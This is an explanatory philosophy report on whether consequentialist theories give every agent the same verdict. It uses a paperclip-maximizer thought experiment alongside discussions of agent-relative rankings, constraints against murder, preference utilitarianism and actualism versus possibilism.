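# Does consequentialism give the same verdict for every agent? An agent's values and the meaning of "should"

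## What is being asked?

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which what an agent should do depends only on how the outcomes of its options rank. The best known is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who ranked outcomes by the balance of pleasure over pain for everyone concerned. The general definition also covers agents that aren't human and agents that don't care about pleasure and pain. Should an agent that wants something else entirely still do what anyone else in its place should do, or should it bring about whatever it wants?

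Three agents face the same choice between two options. Option A saves five patients and makes no paperclips. Option B saves nobody and makes a million paperclips. The results are certain, and the options are otherwise alike. The first agent is a doctor who cares about patients. The second is a theorist who accepts a moral theory that ranks outcomes by welfare (how well people's lives go) but who cares about nobody. The theorist agrees that A is the better option but is not moved to choose it. The third is a paperclip maximizer, an imagined artificial agent whose only value is the number of paperclips. An agent's "values" here are whatever in fact moves it to choose, whether good or bad.

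"Consequentialist" and "should" each have more than one use, and the quick answers most people will have about what each chooser should do tend to switch between those uses.

### A ranking and a rule

A consequentialist theory has two parts: a ranking of outcomes, and a rule for getting from the ranking to an act. The usual rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentializing* sets it out, is that an act is right when no available alternative has an outcome that outranks its own. Write o(x) for the outcome of act x, and ≻ for "ranks above". Then:

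x is permissible if and only if there is no available act y such that o(y) ≻ o(x).

If only one act passes this test, that is the act the agent should do.

The rule alone gives no verdict on A and B. Applying it means checking whether o(B) ≻ o(A) or o(A) ≻ o(B), and we can't check either until someone supplies the ranking ≻. Saying that neither outcome outranks the other, so that the agent may choose either option, also supplies a ranking. That ranking treats five deaths and a million paperclips as making no difference, and it needs a defence like any other.

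The permissible act depends on how outcomes are ranked. It is A alone if they are ranked by welfare, and B alone if they are ranked by the number of paperclips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism* gives the example of a theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Neither A nor B changes the number of goats, so on a goat ranking they tie and both are permissible. The entry treats the goat theory as absurd but still consequentialist, because it makes rightness depend only on consequences. A moral theory that ranks outcomes by paperclips would be consequentialist for the same reason, and equally hard to believe.

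A narrower term from the same entry, "evaluative consequentialism", excludes the goat example because it makes rightness depend only on the value of the consequences. Under this definition, someone defending the paperclip ranking has to claim that an outcome is better because it contains more paperclips. Counting paperclips or pointing to an agent that wants them is no longer enough.

The rule can yield moralities very different from utilitarianism. Philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent did the act, including the act itself. A ranking can therefore place any outcome in which the agent tells a lie below any outcome in which the agent does not. The entry on consequentializing uses the Ten Commandments to rank one outcome above another if and only if the agent does not violate the commandments in the first and does violate them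 in the second. With that ranking, the rule implies that lying and murder are wrong. The view that God's will makes them wrong gives the same verdicts but explains them differently.

Some philosophers have argued that every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart of this sort. If they are right, the label "consequentialist" carries little information on its own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes, and there is little point in asking what consequentialism requires of the paperclip maximizer without specifying a ranking. A ranking by total welfare puts A and B in the same order whoever is choosing. Ethical egoism ranks outcomes by how good they are for the agent, so the order may change with the chooser. Philosophers call a theory agent-neutral if it gives every agent the same aim, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims.

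Philosophers disagree about whether agent-relative theories should be called "consequentialist". Some reserve the name for agent-neutral theories, partly because many critics of consequentialism are really objecting to agent-neutrality. Others want a wider term that brings out what egoism and utilitarianism have in common. The narrow definition would settle this report's question by stipulation, since only theories that give every agent the same aim would count as consequentialist. This report uses the wide definition, which leaves the question open.

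The rule has variants as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Several concern the rule more than the ranking. They specify whether actual or foreseeable consequences count, whether the agent must do the best or only well enough, and whether to assess the single act or a general rule that covers it. Most of these differences don't affect the choice between A and B. The results are certain, so the actual and foreseeable consequences are the same. Letting five people die for the sake of stationery would hardly count as doing well enough by a welfare ranking, and it is hard to imagine that a code of rules chosen for its effects on welfare would allow it.

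### Two uses of "consequentialist"

Writers on artificial intelligence often call the paperclip maximizer a consequentialist, by which they mean that it picks its actions in a certain way, not that it holds a moral theory. According to Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, part of an online reference work on AI safety, an agent reasons as a consequentialist when it does X because it predicts that X will lead to an outcome it prefers. "Outcome-directed agent" is a less confusing name for such an agent.

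The article spells out what one has to assume in order to predict what a paperclip maximizer will do. Applied to the present case, the assumptions are these:

- The machine can forecast the results of A and of B.
- It forecasts no paperclips from A and a million from B.
- It prefers outcomes with more paperclips to outcomes with fewer.
- It takes the action that it predicts will lead to more of them.

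These four imply that the machine takes B. None of them refers to right or wrong, or requires the machine to have an opinion about either. Nobody attributes ethics to a chess program that searches many moves ahead, though it too is an outcome-directed agent within the game.

Arbital adds that when forecasts are uncertain, an agent needs more than an order of preference. If one plan yields 400,000 paperclips for certain and another gives an even chance of a million or none, "more is better" does not settle which to take. The agent needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much it matters to the agent. If that number is the count of paperclips, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 and beats the certain 400,000. Moral theories need something similar when results are uncertain, since they then have to rank probability distributions over outcomes. This similarity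 in structure probably explains why one word came to cover both.

A process can produce results without being outcome-directed in the full sense. Natural selection shaped spiders to weave webs that catch prey, but it did so without forecasting that the webs would catch anything. Arbital calls such processes pseudoconsequentialist. The difference shows when circumstances change. When humans began using birth control, a planner whose goal was reproduction would have adjusted at once, but natural selection did not. The paperclip maximizer in the example is, by stipulation, a genuine planner.

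Mixing up the two uses of "consequentialist" leads to a bad argument: the paperclip maximizer is a consequentialist; consequentialists believe that one should bring about the best outcome; so the paperclip maximizer believes that B is best. The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is true only if "consequentialist" means an outcome-directed agent, and the second only if it means someone who holds the moral theory. The machine prefers some outcomes to others, but it may have no belief about which is best. It also need not hold the paperclip theory from the previous section, according to which everybody, including the doctor, should make paperclips.

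The moral theory supplies a test for acts or policies, so it is not a special case of the planning habit with "good results" in place of "results I want". The essay *‘Consequentialism’ in AI systems* describes the planning habit as a four-step procedure: generate plans, predict their consequences, evaluate those consequences, and execute the plan rated best. Its writer finds consequentialist moral theories the most plausible, but adds that in most cases the best policy for him looks nothing like this procedure. These views are consistent, because an agent can pass the moral theory's test without going through the four steps. A doctor who follows a well-made emergency protocol may save more patients than one who stops at each bed to calculate, and in that case the protocol ranks higher on welfare.

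An agent can be outcome-directed without accepting consequentialism. The doctor, for example, may never have thought about moral theory. An agent can also accept consequentialism without planning in an outcome-directed way, so we can't tell how the theorist plans a day just from knowing that the theorist accepts it.

### Three sentences about the machine

Even with "consequentialist" sorted out, "should" causes trouble of its own. Compare three sentences:

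- Morally, the machine should choose A.
- Given what it wants, the machine should choose B.
- The machine will choose B.

On a welfare-ranking morality, all three sentences are true, even though they seem to conflict. To assess a "should" sentence, we need a standard, which is a ranking or set of rules to judge the action by. The first sentence uses a moral standard, which does not depend on what the machine wants. The second is advice, and its standard is how well an action serves the agent's own values. The third is a forecast and uses no standard.

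Philippa Foot gives the classic illustration in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). Suppose we tell a traveller he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home. If we then learn that he has decided to go somewhere else, we will most likely have to take the advice back. We must also take it back if the train does not go to his home, or if there is a better way of getting there. But nobody can rebut the claim that he morally should do something by showing that it would not serve his interests or desires.

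Foot also noticed that this second kind of "should" is not confined to morality. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room does not apologise for a mistake on learning that the member resigns tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation there, because the club's rule is enough to support the instruction. So the fact that "the machine should choose A" still holds when the machine is indifferent shows only that the sentence rests on a standard other than the machine's wants. It does not settle whether the standard gives the machine any reason to comply, or how the standard gets into the meaning of "should", on which philosophers differ.

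We can distinguish the three sentences by changing the case and seeing which ones we have to withdraw. If the machine loved patients instead of paperclips, the advice and the forecast would both switch to A, but the moral sentence would stay the same. If the machine still loved paperclips but the five patients would recover under either option, the moral sentence would lose its support, and the other two would be unaffected. If instead somebody had swapped the labels on the controls, so that the machine pressed A while believing it was pressing B, the forecast would be false. The advice would still be good, because the machine should choose B by its own values, and a bystander who knew about the labels could tell it so.

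That last variation shows that "should", used as advice, can differ from "will" even for a machine that always pursues paperclips, because any agent with limited knowledge can fail to do what would best serve its values. The natural objection that "should" adds nothing to "will" would be correct if the machine never erred.

With a welfare ranking as the moral standard, and no mistakes about the controls, the example comes out like this:

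| Chooser | Morally should choose | Should choose, given its own values | Will choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A | A | A |
| Theorist who cares about nobody | A | Not settled by the description | Not settled by the description |
| Paperclip maximizer | A | B | B |

The three answers agree for the doctor, as they roughly do for decent people on an ordinary day. This may be why people can usually say "should" without specifying which sense they mean. The theorist is unusual in caring about neither patients nor paperclips, so there is nothing yet to base advice on. If the theorist wanted a promotion or a quiet afternoon, that desire could decide the advice either way without changing the answer in the first column.

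Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes the entries in the first column true. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts and that they do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no such facts. Smith (1989) describes one kind of anti-realism, associated with R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn, on which moral judgements do not express beliefs. Its defenders then have to explain why moral judgements are so much like statements of belief, for instance in that they can be negated and used in "if" clauses.

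This dispute is independent of the one about verdicts. A realist can be an egoist who thinks it is an objective fact that each agent should look after itself, which gives different agents different aims. An anti-realist can rank outcomes by welfare, apply that ranking to every agent, and judge as firmly as any realist that the paperclip maximizer should choose A.

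## Does a consequentialist theory give every agent the same aim?

Utilitarianism gives every agent the same aim, but ethical egoism does not, though both count as consequentialism in the wide sense. Thomas Nagel distinguished these two kinds of theory in 1970, and Derek Parfit gave them their current names, "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative", in 1984. Nagel began with reasons. He held that a general principle underlies every reason, and he asked whether that principle has to mention the person whose reason it is.

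The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the idea with a person, p, who has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. The principle might be that p has reason to do whatever will make someone happy. This principle is agent-neutral, and the friendship is incidental, since p would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call as much. Or the principle might be that p has reason to do whatever will make p's friend happy. This principle is agent-relative because its condition mentions p, so p may have a reason to call that somebody who has never met the friend lacks.

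Parfit applied the distinction to whole theories by asking what aims they give. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, illustrates this with rules about honesty. "Each agent must not tell lies" gives Akira the aim that Akira doesn't lie and Mia the aim that Mia doesn't lie. "Each agent must do their best to ensure that everyone is honest" gives them both the same aim. Hammerton grants that this second rule, like any agent-neutral rule, can be redescribed as giving each agent a different aim, so that Akira's aim is that *Akira* ensures honesty. But no redescription of the rule against lying turns it into a common aim. Strictly, then, a theory is agent-neutral if we can read all its rules as giving everyone the same aim.

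An agent-neutral consequentialist theory uses one ranking of outcomes, ≻, to evaluate everyone's acts. An agent-relative theory has a separate ranking, ≻ᵢ, for each agent i. Act x is then permissible for i if and only if there is no available act y such that o(y) ≻ᵢ o(x), where o(x) is the outcome of x. The theory assigns ≻ᵢ to i, and this ranking need not match i's own preferences.

### One aim, different acts

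People who share an aim may still need to act differently. If a surgeon and a hospital porter both aim to save the most patients in an emergency, the surgeon should operate and the porter, who can't, should fetch blood. Hammerton calls the shared aim "ultimate" and the more specific aims "derived". One person may best reduce lying by punishing liars and another by rewarding honesty.

An agent-neutral theory can give weight to family ties. If it ranks outcomes by how many parents look after their own children, it will usually require each parent to look after their own child. To test whether a theory is agent-relative, we need a case where the common aim and the personal one conflict. Hammerton describes a father, Kimbo, who has one dose of antivenom. A snake has bitten his daughter and two children he has no ties to. His daughter needs the whole dose, while the other two need half each, which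 their own parents would give them. If the aim is that as many parents as possible save their children, Kimbo should give the dose to the other parents. Many people judge that he should save his daughter, and so they give him an aim that the other parents don't share.

### Franz, Hans and Jens

Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, discusses a simpler case. Hans and Jens are each about to commit a murder, and Franz can prevent both murders only by committing one himself. On the common-sense view, it would still be wrong for him to do so. Philosophers call a prohibition a constraint if it forbids an act even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind.

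Suppose a consequentialist theory gives every murder a value of −1 and nothing else differs between the outcomes. If Franz murders, there is one murder, so the outcome is worth −1. If he refrains, others commit two murders, so the outcome is worth −2. The theory therefore implies that Franz should murder.

A consequentialist who dislikes this result might try changing the values. Counting a murder as worse than an accidental death could stop Franz from murdering to prevent accidents, but here he would be murdering to prevent other murders. Counting Franz's murder as −10 in everybody's ranking does make him refrain, since the two murders he could prevent total only −2. But then Hans should murder if that is the only way to stop Franz (−1 against −10), and Hans and Jens should both murder if it takes two of them (−2 against −10). There is also nothing special about Franz, whom Schroeder says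 he chose arbitrarily.

No other choice of numbers will help, and Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, sets out the proof. Write H for the outcome in which only Hans murders, J&F for the one in which Jens and Franz both do, and so on. If Hans may not murder to stop the other two, then J&F ≻ H. If Jens may not, then H&F ≻ J. Assume also that adding a murder always makes things worse, so that H ≻ H&F and J ≻ J&F. Putting these together:

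J&F ≻ H ≻ H&F ≻ J ≻ J&F

J&F outranks itself, which can't happen in a consistent ranking. So a single ranking of these outcomes can't forbid all three men to murder.

The way out is to give each man a ranking in which his own murder counts as −10 and anybody else's as −1. Franz's choice then looks like this:

| Ranking | Franz murders; Hans and Jens don't | Franz refrains; Hans and Jens murder |
|---|---|---|
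| One ranking for all, every murder −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Franz's ranking | −10 | −2 |
| Hans's ranking | −1 | −11 |
| A bystander's ranking | −1 | −2 |

Franz should now refrain, and by the same arithmetic so should Hans and Jens if they are ever in his place. But the constraint is not absolute, because with these numbers Franz should still murder to prevent eleven murders (−10 against −11). It would be absolute only if a murder by Franz ranked as worse than any number of murders by other people.

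Hans ranks the outcome in which Franz murders (−1) above the one in which Franz refrains (−11). Hans must still agree that Franz should refrain, because on this theory what an agent should do depends on that agent's own ranking. Different agents can correctly rank the same outcome differently, but, as Hammerton stresses, each act has only one correct verdict, which everyone must accept. So an agent-relative theory is not a form of relativism about moral judgments.

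### Why relativize the ranking?

According to Hammerton, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was the first to propose a consequentialism with relative rankings, in 1982. James Dreier, Douglas Portmore and Michael Smith later defended versions of it. They wanted to keep what they found attractive in utilitarianism without accepting its conclusion about Franz. Portmore is attracted to the idea that it can never be wrong to produce the best available state of affairs. Anyone who simply adds a rule against murder has to explain why Franz should make the world worse, but no such explanation seems necessary if the outcome in which he refrains is best relative to him. Dreier suggests that people with ordinary moral views are already maximizing the good in this relative sense.

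The relative ranking seems ad hoc unless something besides the desired verdict supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a rationale, using an example in which Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander has no good reason to prefer two broken promises to one, but Abe does, because he has a special responsibility to keep his own promises and none to make Bert and Carl keep theirs.

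Sen also offered an analogy. Mount Everest may be beautiful from five miles south but not from five miles east, and both claims can be objective. Perhaps outcomes, too, are objectively good from one position and bad from another. Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, doubts this. The two viewers of Everest receive different light, which explains why both can be right. When a boy breaks his leg, his father may call it terrible while a neighbour thinks it merely a shame, but no two patterns of "moral light" explain how both could be right. The closest Regan can come to Sen's idea is that the father ought to *care* more, which seems to him a different idea.

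### Orangeology

Schroeder has a related complaint, that it is unclear what "good-*relative-to*" means. According to egoism, agents should do what is good *for* them, and everyone knows what that means. On the new theory, they should do what is good-*relative-to* them. This has to mean something else, since keeping a promise can be bad for the person who keeps it and still be what they ought to do.

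We could treat "good-relative-to" as a technical term like "electron", which gets its whole meaning from the theory that uses it. Then any other word could replace "good" without changing the theory. Schroeder imagines a theory called Agent-Relative Orangeology, on which every agent ought to bring about the most of what is orange-relative-to that agent. If both relations are mere theoretical posits, the two theories differ only in name. Nobody finds Orangeology compelling, so if the original theory is compelling, we must have understood something about "good-relative-to" before we had the theory.

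Schroeder doubts that we did. He argues that adding "from Franz's point of view" doesn't help. If it describes how Franz sees things, then Franz sees them wrongly, because the situation is symmetrical and his murder isn't worse than the other two. Another suggestion is that "good" works like "I" and shifts with the speaker, so that when Franz uses it, it means good-relative-to-Franz. Each of the three could then say truly that his own murder would be worse than the other two put together. But Franz could also say that Hans speaks truly when he calls his own murders worse than Franz's, and then add that they aren't worse, which is not how anyone talks.

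A "good" whose meaning shifts with the speaker also fails to preserve the attractive idea that *anyone* may bring about the best outcome. Schroeder (2006) shows why in *Not So Promising After All*. If Franz uses "best" to mean best relative to Franz, then he is saying that Hans may bring about whatever is best relative to Franz. That would let Hans murder to stop Franz and Jens, which the constraint forbids. Each man can truly say "I may bring about the best outcome", but it doesn't follow that everyone may. Similarly, "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, but it doesn't follow that everyone is here now.

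Schroeder denies that the theory inherits the appeal of consequentialism just by sounding like it. None of this makes the theory false, and he doesn't claim that it does.

Portmore replied that we can explain both kinds of value by what it is fitting to prefer. One outcome is better than another if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it, and better-relative-to-Franz if it is fitting for Franz to prefer it. Schroeder answers with a short derivation:

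1. It is better if Franz murders, since there is then one murder instead of two. (Without this there was no puzzle.)
2. So it is fitting for everyone to prefer that he does.
3. Franz is one of everyone, so it is fitting for him to prefer it too.
4. So his murdering is better-relative-to-Franz, and the constraint has gone.

Suikkanen (2009), in *Consequentialism, Constraints and the Good-Relative-to*, rejects the second step. He defines the better outcome as the one it would be fitting for an impartial spectator to prefer. This spectator is an imaginary person who has no ties to anyone and takes no part in the events. The spectator should prefer one murder to two, but Franz's own involvement can make a different preference fitting for him. Suikkanen says Franz should still care a good deal about which outcome is better, though not so much that it always decides what he does.

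This seems to give "good-relative-to" a meaning we can grasp. But it conflicts with the claim that anyone may bring about the best outcome, because on this account the outcome in which Franz murders *is* best, and Franz may not bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that drops this claim and says instead that agents may bring about whatever outcome they *ought to prefer*. We do have views about what people ought to prefer that don't depend on our views about what anyone ought to do. If Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, a mother may think that he ought to save the larger group but that she ought to prefer that he save the smaller one, because her child is in it. It is less clear that we have a view about what Franz ought to prefer apart from our view that he shouldn't murder.

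### What relative rankings cost

Even if the notion makes sense, Regan asks why agents should act on their own ranking. If an outcome is good from one man's position and bad from his neighbour's, and both evaluations are equally correct, the evaluations alone give him no reason to act on the first rather than the second. Answering "because it's mine" only restates which position he occupies. Regan admits that this argument is weaker than his others, and a defender could reply that special responsibility provides the missing reason.

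He also raises a practical problem. The bystander in the table prefers one murder to two, so if Franz asks for advice, the bystander should apparently urge him to commit a murder that the same theory forbids. Defenders could add a separate duty to advise people sincerely. Regan answers that we influence one another in countless ways besides giving advice, and that the same conflict will arise there.

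When everyone follows an agent-relative theory, the outcome can also be worse by that theory's own standard than if they had all acted differently. Suppose each of two fathers can give his own child a benefit of 2 or the other man's child a benefit of 3, and each follows a theory on which his own child counts double. Helping his own child is then worth 4 to each father, and helping the other's is worth 3, so each helps his own. Each child gets 2, and the result is worth 4 + 2 = 6 on each father's ranking. If both had helped the other's child, each child would have got 3, and the result would have been worth 6 + 3 = 9 on each ranking. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, the standard puzzle in which two people who each choose what is best for themselves both end up worse off. If the fathers had followed an agent-neutral theory that counted the children equally, each would have helped the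 other's child, and they would have reached the result worth 9.

### One ranking with a first-person view

Howard tries to forbid Franz's murder without any relative value. He starts from subjective consequentialism, the view that agents should choose by the outcomes they expect, whatever actually happens. Suppose Lois Lane has enough battery for one call before aliens destroy the world. She can ring Superman or her colleague Clark Kent, and she doesn't know that they are the same man. To her, Superman's arrival is worth 10 and Clark's is worth 1. She thinks there is a 99% chance that the man she means to ring will come and a 1% chance that the other will. Ringing Superman has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, and ringing Clark has an expected value of 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09. She should therefore ring Superman, though either call would bring the same person. So expected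 outcomes can differ in value even when they differ only in how the agent thinks of them.

Franz can think of his murder in a way nobody else can, as "*I* murder". Call that outcome I(F), and define I(H) and I(J) the same way. Hans can consider "Franz murders" but never I(F), so I(F) bears only on what Franz should do. A single ranking can then say:

H&J = H&F = J&F ≻ I(H) = I(J) = I(F)

Each man has to choose between murdering and letting two others murder, and under this one ranking each should refrain. The impossible chain no longer arises, because it depended on treating the murder Hans considers committing as the same outcome that the others compare with the murders they would commit.

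The view implies an odd sort of badness. A bystander should still rank "Franz murders" above "Hans and Jens murder", and the ranking puts the second above I(F). So the same murder ranks lower as Franz thinks of it than as the bystander does. This looks like a moral difference without a factual one. Howard replies that value belongs to the expected outcome, which is a representation, and that two representations of the same thing can differ in value, as two paintings of one landscape can differ in beauty. This makes the view coherent, but he concedes that it is puzzling. He claims only to have shown that constraints are consistent with agent-neutral value, not to have proved the ranking correct.

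By Parfit's test, Howard's theory apparently doesn't give everyone the same aim, since it gives Franz the aim that Franz not murder and Hans the aim that Hans not murder. Howard himself says that expected outcomes are already agent-relative, so the relativity is now in the outcomes being ranked rather than in the ranking.

Other philosophers have looked for an aim that all agents really do share. Dougherty and Setiya suggest that killing in order to prevent killings is a distinct kind of act, and that everyone should give priority to preventing it. Of the three murders, only Franz's would be of that kind. Hammerton objects that this doesn't cover an agent who can prevent either a revenge killing they would commit or one that somebody else would. The constraint requires them to prevent their own first, which doesn't follow from any common aim about killings done to prevent killings.

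### Position and values

So far the rankings have varied only with the agent's position, such as who commits the murder, who made the promise or whose child is involved. They have not depended on what the agents wanted.

Suppose Kimbo doesn't love his daughter and would be glad to be rid of her. He is still her father, so a theory on which parents should favour their own children implies that he should give her the antivenom. The theory doesn't give this aim to a neighbour who adores the girl, because the neighbour isn't her parent. Similarly, suppose a paperclip maximizer is in Franz's place and the murder would also produce a million paperclips. The theory's ranking for the machine counts a murder it commits as −10 and the paperclips as nothing, so it should refrain, though it will presumably murder anyway. Hammerton makes the general point that an outcome can be good relative to an agent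 without its value depending on anything in that agent's mind.

Rankings of outcomes can depend on agents' minds without differing between agents. On the account of value associated with Smith, to judge one outcome better than another is to judge that you would prefer it if your preferences were fully informed, coherent and unified. If all possible agents would end up with the same preferences under these conditions, they would all have the same ranking. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone may hold that we have reasons only because of what we would want if we were well informed, and still think those reasons support an agent-neutral basic principle, which is to promote welfare, no matter whose.

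The mathematics doesn't determine what an agent's ranking must depend on. Regan imagines a theory on which one man should value wilderness and his neighbour should ignore it and value energy-intensive activities, for no reason. This violates universalizability, the requirement that a moral theory treat like cases alike. "Help your own child" meets the requirement, because under that description two fathers must do the same thing. "Bring about whatever you most want" seems to meet it too, since it is also one instruction for everybody. Universalizability therefore rules out arbitrary assignments, but it doesn't settle whether an agent's ranking should depend on the agent's position or values.

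### What egoism tells an agent to want

Egoism, the oldest agent-relative theory, holds that people should do what is best for them, which may differ from what they want. Schroeder points out that rain is good for trees, and trees presumably want nothing. Someone who longs to ruin himself for the sake of revenge wants something that is bad for him, so egoism implies that he should give it up.

Philosophers disagree about whether egoism is a form of consequentialism. G. E. Moore thought that egoists contradict themselves. Regan thinks they don't, but that they can't explain why acts are right by how good the outcomes are. He takes that kind of explanation to be the central idea of consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts egoism as consequentialist because egoists and utilitarians both derive what agents should do from what agents ought to prefer. Utilitarians say that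 agents ought to prefer more pleasure overall, and egoists say that they ought to prefer more for themselves. On either theory, an agent's actual preferences can be mistaken.

Egoism's verdict on the paperclip maximizer therefore depends on what is good for such a machine. If only pleasure is good for anyone, and the machine feels none, then saving the patients and making the paperclips are equally good for it, and egoism permits either, even though it wants paperclips. But some philosophers think that a thing's good consists in getting what it wants. If they are right, and if their theory covers machines, egoism requires this one to make the paperclips. Preference utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how far they satisfy everyone's desires, would have to count the machine's desire alongside those of the five patients.

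## When do an agent's own values change the verdict?

An agent-neutral theory ranks outcomes the same way for every agent, which might suggest that an agent's values never affect what it should do. A commenter on Chappell's blog post *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014) raised paperclip maximizers as a difficulty. Chappell replied that they are no special problem for consequentialism, since any moral theory can face an agent that asks why it should be moral.

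An agent's values can change a consequentialist theory's verdict without changing its standard for ranking outcomes, because those values are facts about the world that the theory has to take into account. Satisfying a want may be part of somebody's welfare, in which case it makes an outcome better. An agent's wants also affect what it will do next, and therefore what will follow from what it does now.

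### Ten people and ten thousand paperclip-wanters

Preference utilitarianism is the obvious example of a theory that defines people's welfare by what they want. The economist John Harsanyi defended it in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* by appealing to "preference autonomy", the principle that only a person's own wants can be the ultimate test of what is good for them.

Harsanyi was writing about people, but the principle may apply to other agents too. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik imagines conscious aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. A preference utilitarian would have to care at least somewhat about whether they reach it. Tomasik admits that this may seem preposterous, but he finds some things humans care about no less absurd.

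Suppose a factory can melt down a village's houses for steel. Ten people would each lose 100 units of preference satisfaction, and 10,000 minds that want only paperclips would each gain 1. The total change is:

10 × (−100) + 10,000 × 1 = −1,000 + 10,000 = +9,000

So the factory should make the paperclips. The theory gives this verdict to whoever runs the factory, even a human who loves the villagers and would hate to do it. Harsanyi distinguishes people's personal preferences, which usually favour themselves and their families, from their moral preferences, which by definition give everyone's interests the same weight. In theory, people with very different personal preferences will tend to have similar moral preferences if they agree about the facts.

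The manager's own wants count in the sum, and they could decide the result. With only 1,000 paperclip-wanters, the gains and losses cancel out. If the manager would also gain 1 unit from the paperclips, the total is +1 and the factory should make them; if the manager would lose 1 unit, the total is −1 and it shouldn't. But a bystander's wants would have changed the sum in the same way, and the manager has to accept the result no matter whose wants decide it. On an agent-relative ranking, by contrast, the manager could have an aim that the bystander lacked.

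These sums assume that we can compare one mind's gain with another's loss. This is hard because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can learn from Jones's choices which of two things Jones prefers, but not whether that preference is stronger than Smith's. Harsanyi thinks we manage by imagining ourselves in the other person's place, with their tastes and upbringing, and assuming that they otherwise react much as we would. He concedes that no observation can test this assumption. The assumption seems reasonable for the ten villagers, but less so for a mind that wants only paperclips, since we don't know how much of our psychology it shares.

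If the true value of each such mind's gain is w, the total is 10,000w − 1,000, which is positive only if w is greater than 0.1. Tomasik is willing to give some agents so little weight that he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. A preference utilitarian could similarly argue that w is below 0.1, but with a million paperclip-wanters the threshold would fall to 0.001.

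### Which wants count?

A utilitarian can avoid the result by giving up the preference account of welfare. On hedonism, only pleasure and pain count, so minds that feel nothing add nothing to the total. This doesn't help if the 10,000 enjoy getting paperclips. Tomasik also sketches an argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent would have something like emotions, because it would have drives and reflect on how to fulfil them. If so, hedonists can't assume that the 10,000 feel nothing.

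Hedonists could instead leave the houses standing and trick the minds into believing that the paperclips exist. This would give the minds the same pleasure without harming the villagers. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), counts such possibilities against hedonism. He argues that people want actual success and love, and would not settle for an illusion even if they couldn't tell the difference.

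On an objective account of welfare, some things are good for us whether or not we want them, such as friendship and knowledge, but probably not paperclips. Critics of the preference account deny that someone who wants to spend a lifetime learning to write as small as possible would be better off for doing so, and they can say the same about paperclips. However, many people would put achievement on the list, and filling a valley with paperclips might be an achievement for a mind that had always wanted to do it. Harsanyi objects more generally, in arguing against G. E. Moore's list of valuable mental states, that if people don't aim only at the items on a list, it is hard to see how anyone could prove that they should.

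Harsanyi's own theory doesn't count every preference either. It counts the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. For example, a patient with pneumonia who asks for the wrong medicine really prefers the right one. Harsanyi also excludes compulsions, such as a neurotic's urge to wash his hands repeatedly, because they go against what the person wants at a deeper level. Neither restriction excludes the wish for paperclips, because the 10,000 minds may be well informed and careful, and may want nothing else at a deeper level.

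He then excludes antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of ill will. But the paperclip-wanters have no ill will towards the villagers, and would be just as pleased with steel from a scrapyard. Harsanyi mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's broader proposal that we need respect only "legitimate" interests, but complains that Nelson gave no clear criterion for them.

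If preference utilitarians declared that a wish for paperclips doesn't count because paperclips are worthless, they would be judging wants by the value of their objects, which preference autonomy was supposed to rule out. Unless they can defend a low value for w, they seem to have to accept a verdict that favors paperclips.

### Professor Procrastinate

The chooser's motives can also matter on a theory that gives preferences no weight at all. The standard example is due to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version of it in 1986. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. We can put numbers on the outcomes:

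- If he accepts and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job offer (10).
- If he declines, the student gets mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate offer (5).
- If he accepts and doesn't write them, the student gets no offer (0).

The professor is able to write the comments. But if he accepts, he will freely choose not to.

Under the consequentialist rule, we compare the outcomes of accepting and declining. Declining is worth 5, but the value of accepting is disputed. Actualists say it is 0, because that is the value of what would actually follow, so he should decline. Possibilists hold that agents should do whatever belongs to the best series of acts they can perform over the rest of their lives. His best series is to accept and then write, which is worth 10, so he should accept. Both sides rank the outcomes the same way, and they can agree about what he is able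 to do.

Now suppose he is a more conscientious man, who would write the comments if he accepted:

| The professor | Outcome if he accepts | Outcome if he declines | Actualist verdict | Possibilist verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would not write | 0 | 5 | Decline | Accept |
| Would write | 10 | 5 | Accept | Accept |

According to actualism, changing his motives changes what he should do. Actualists treat his future conduct the way any consequentialist treats the weather or other people's behaviour, as something that affects how an act turns out. If he is unsure whether he will write, he can assign writing a probability p. Accepting then has an expected value of 10p, which is more than 5 only if p is above one half.

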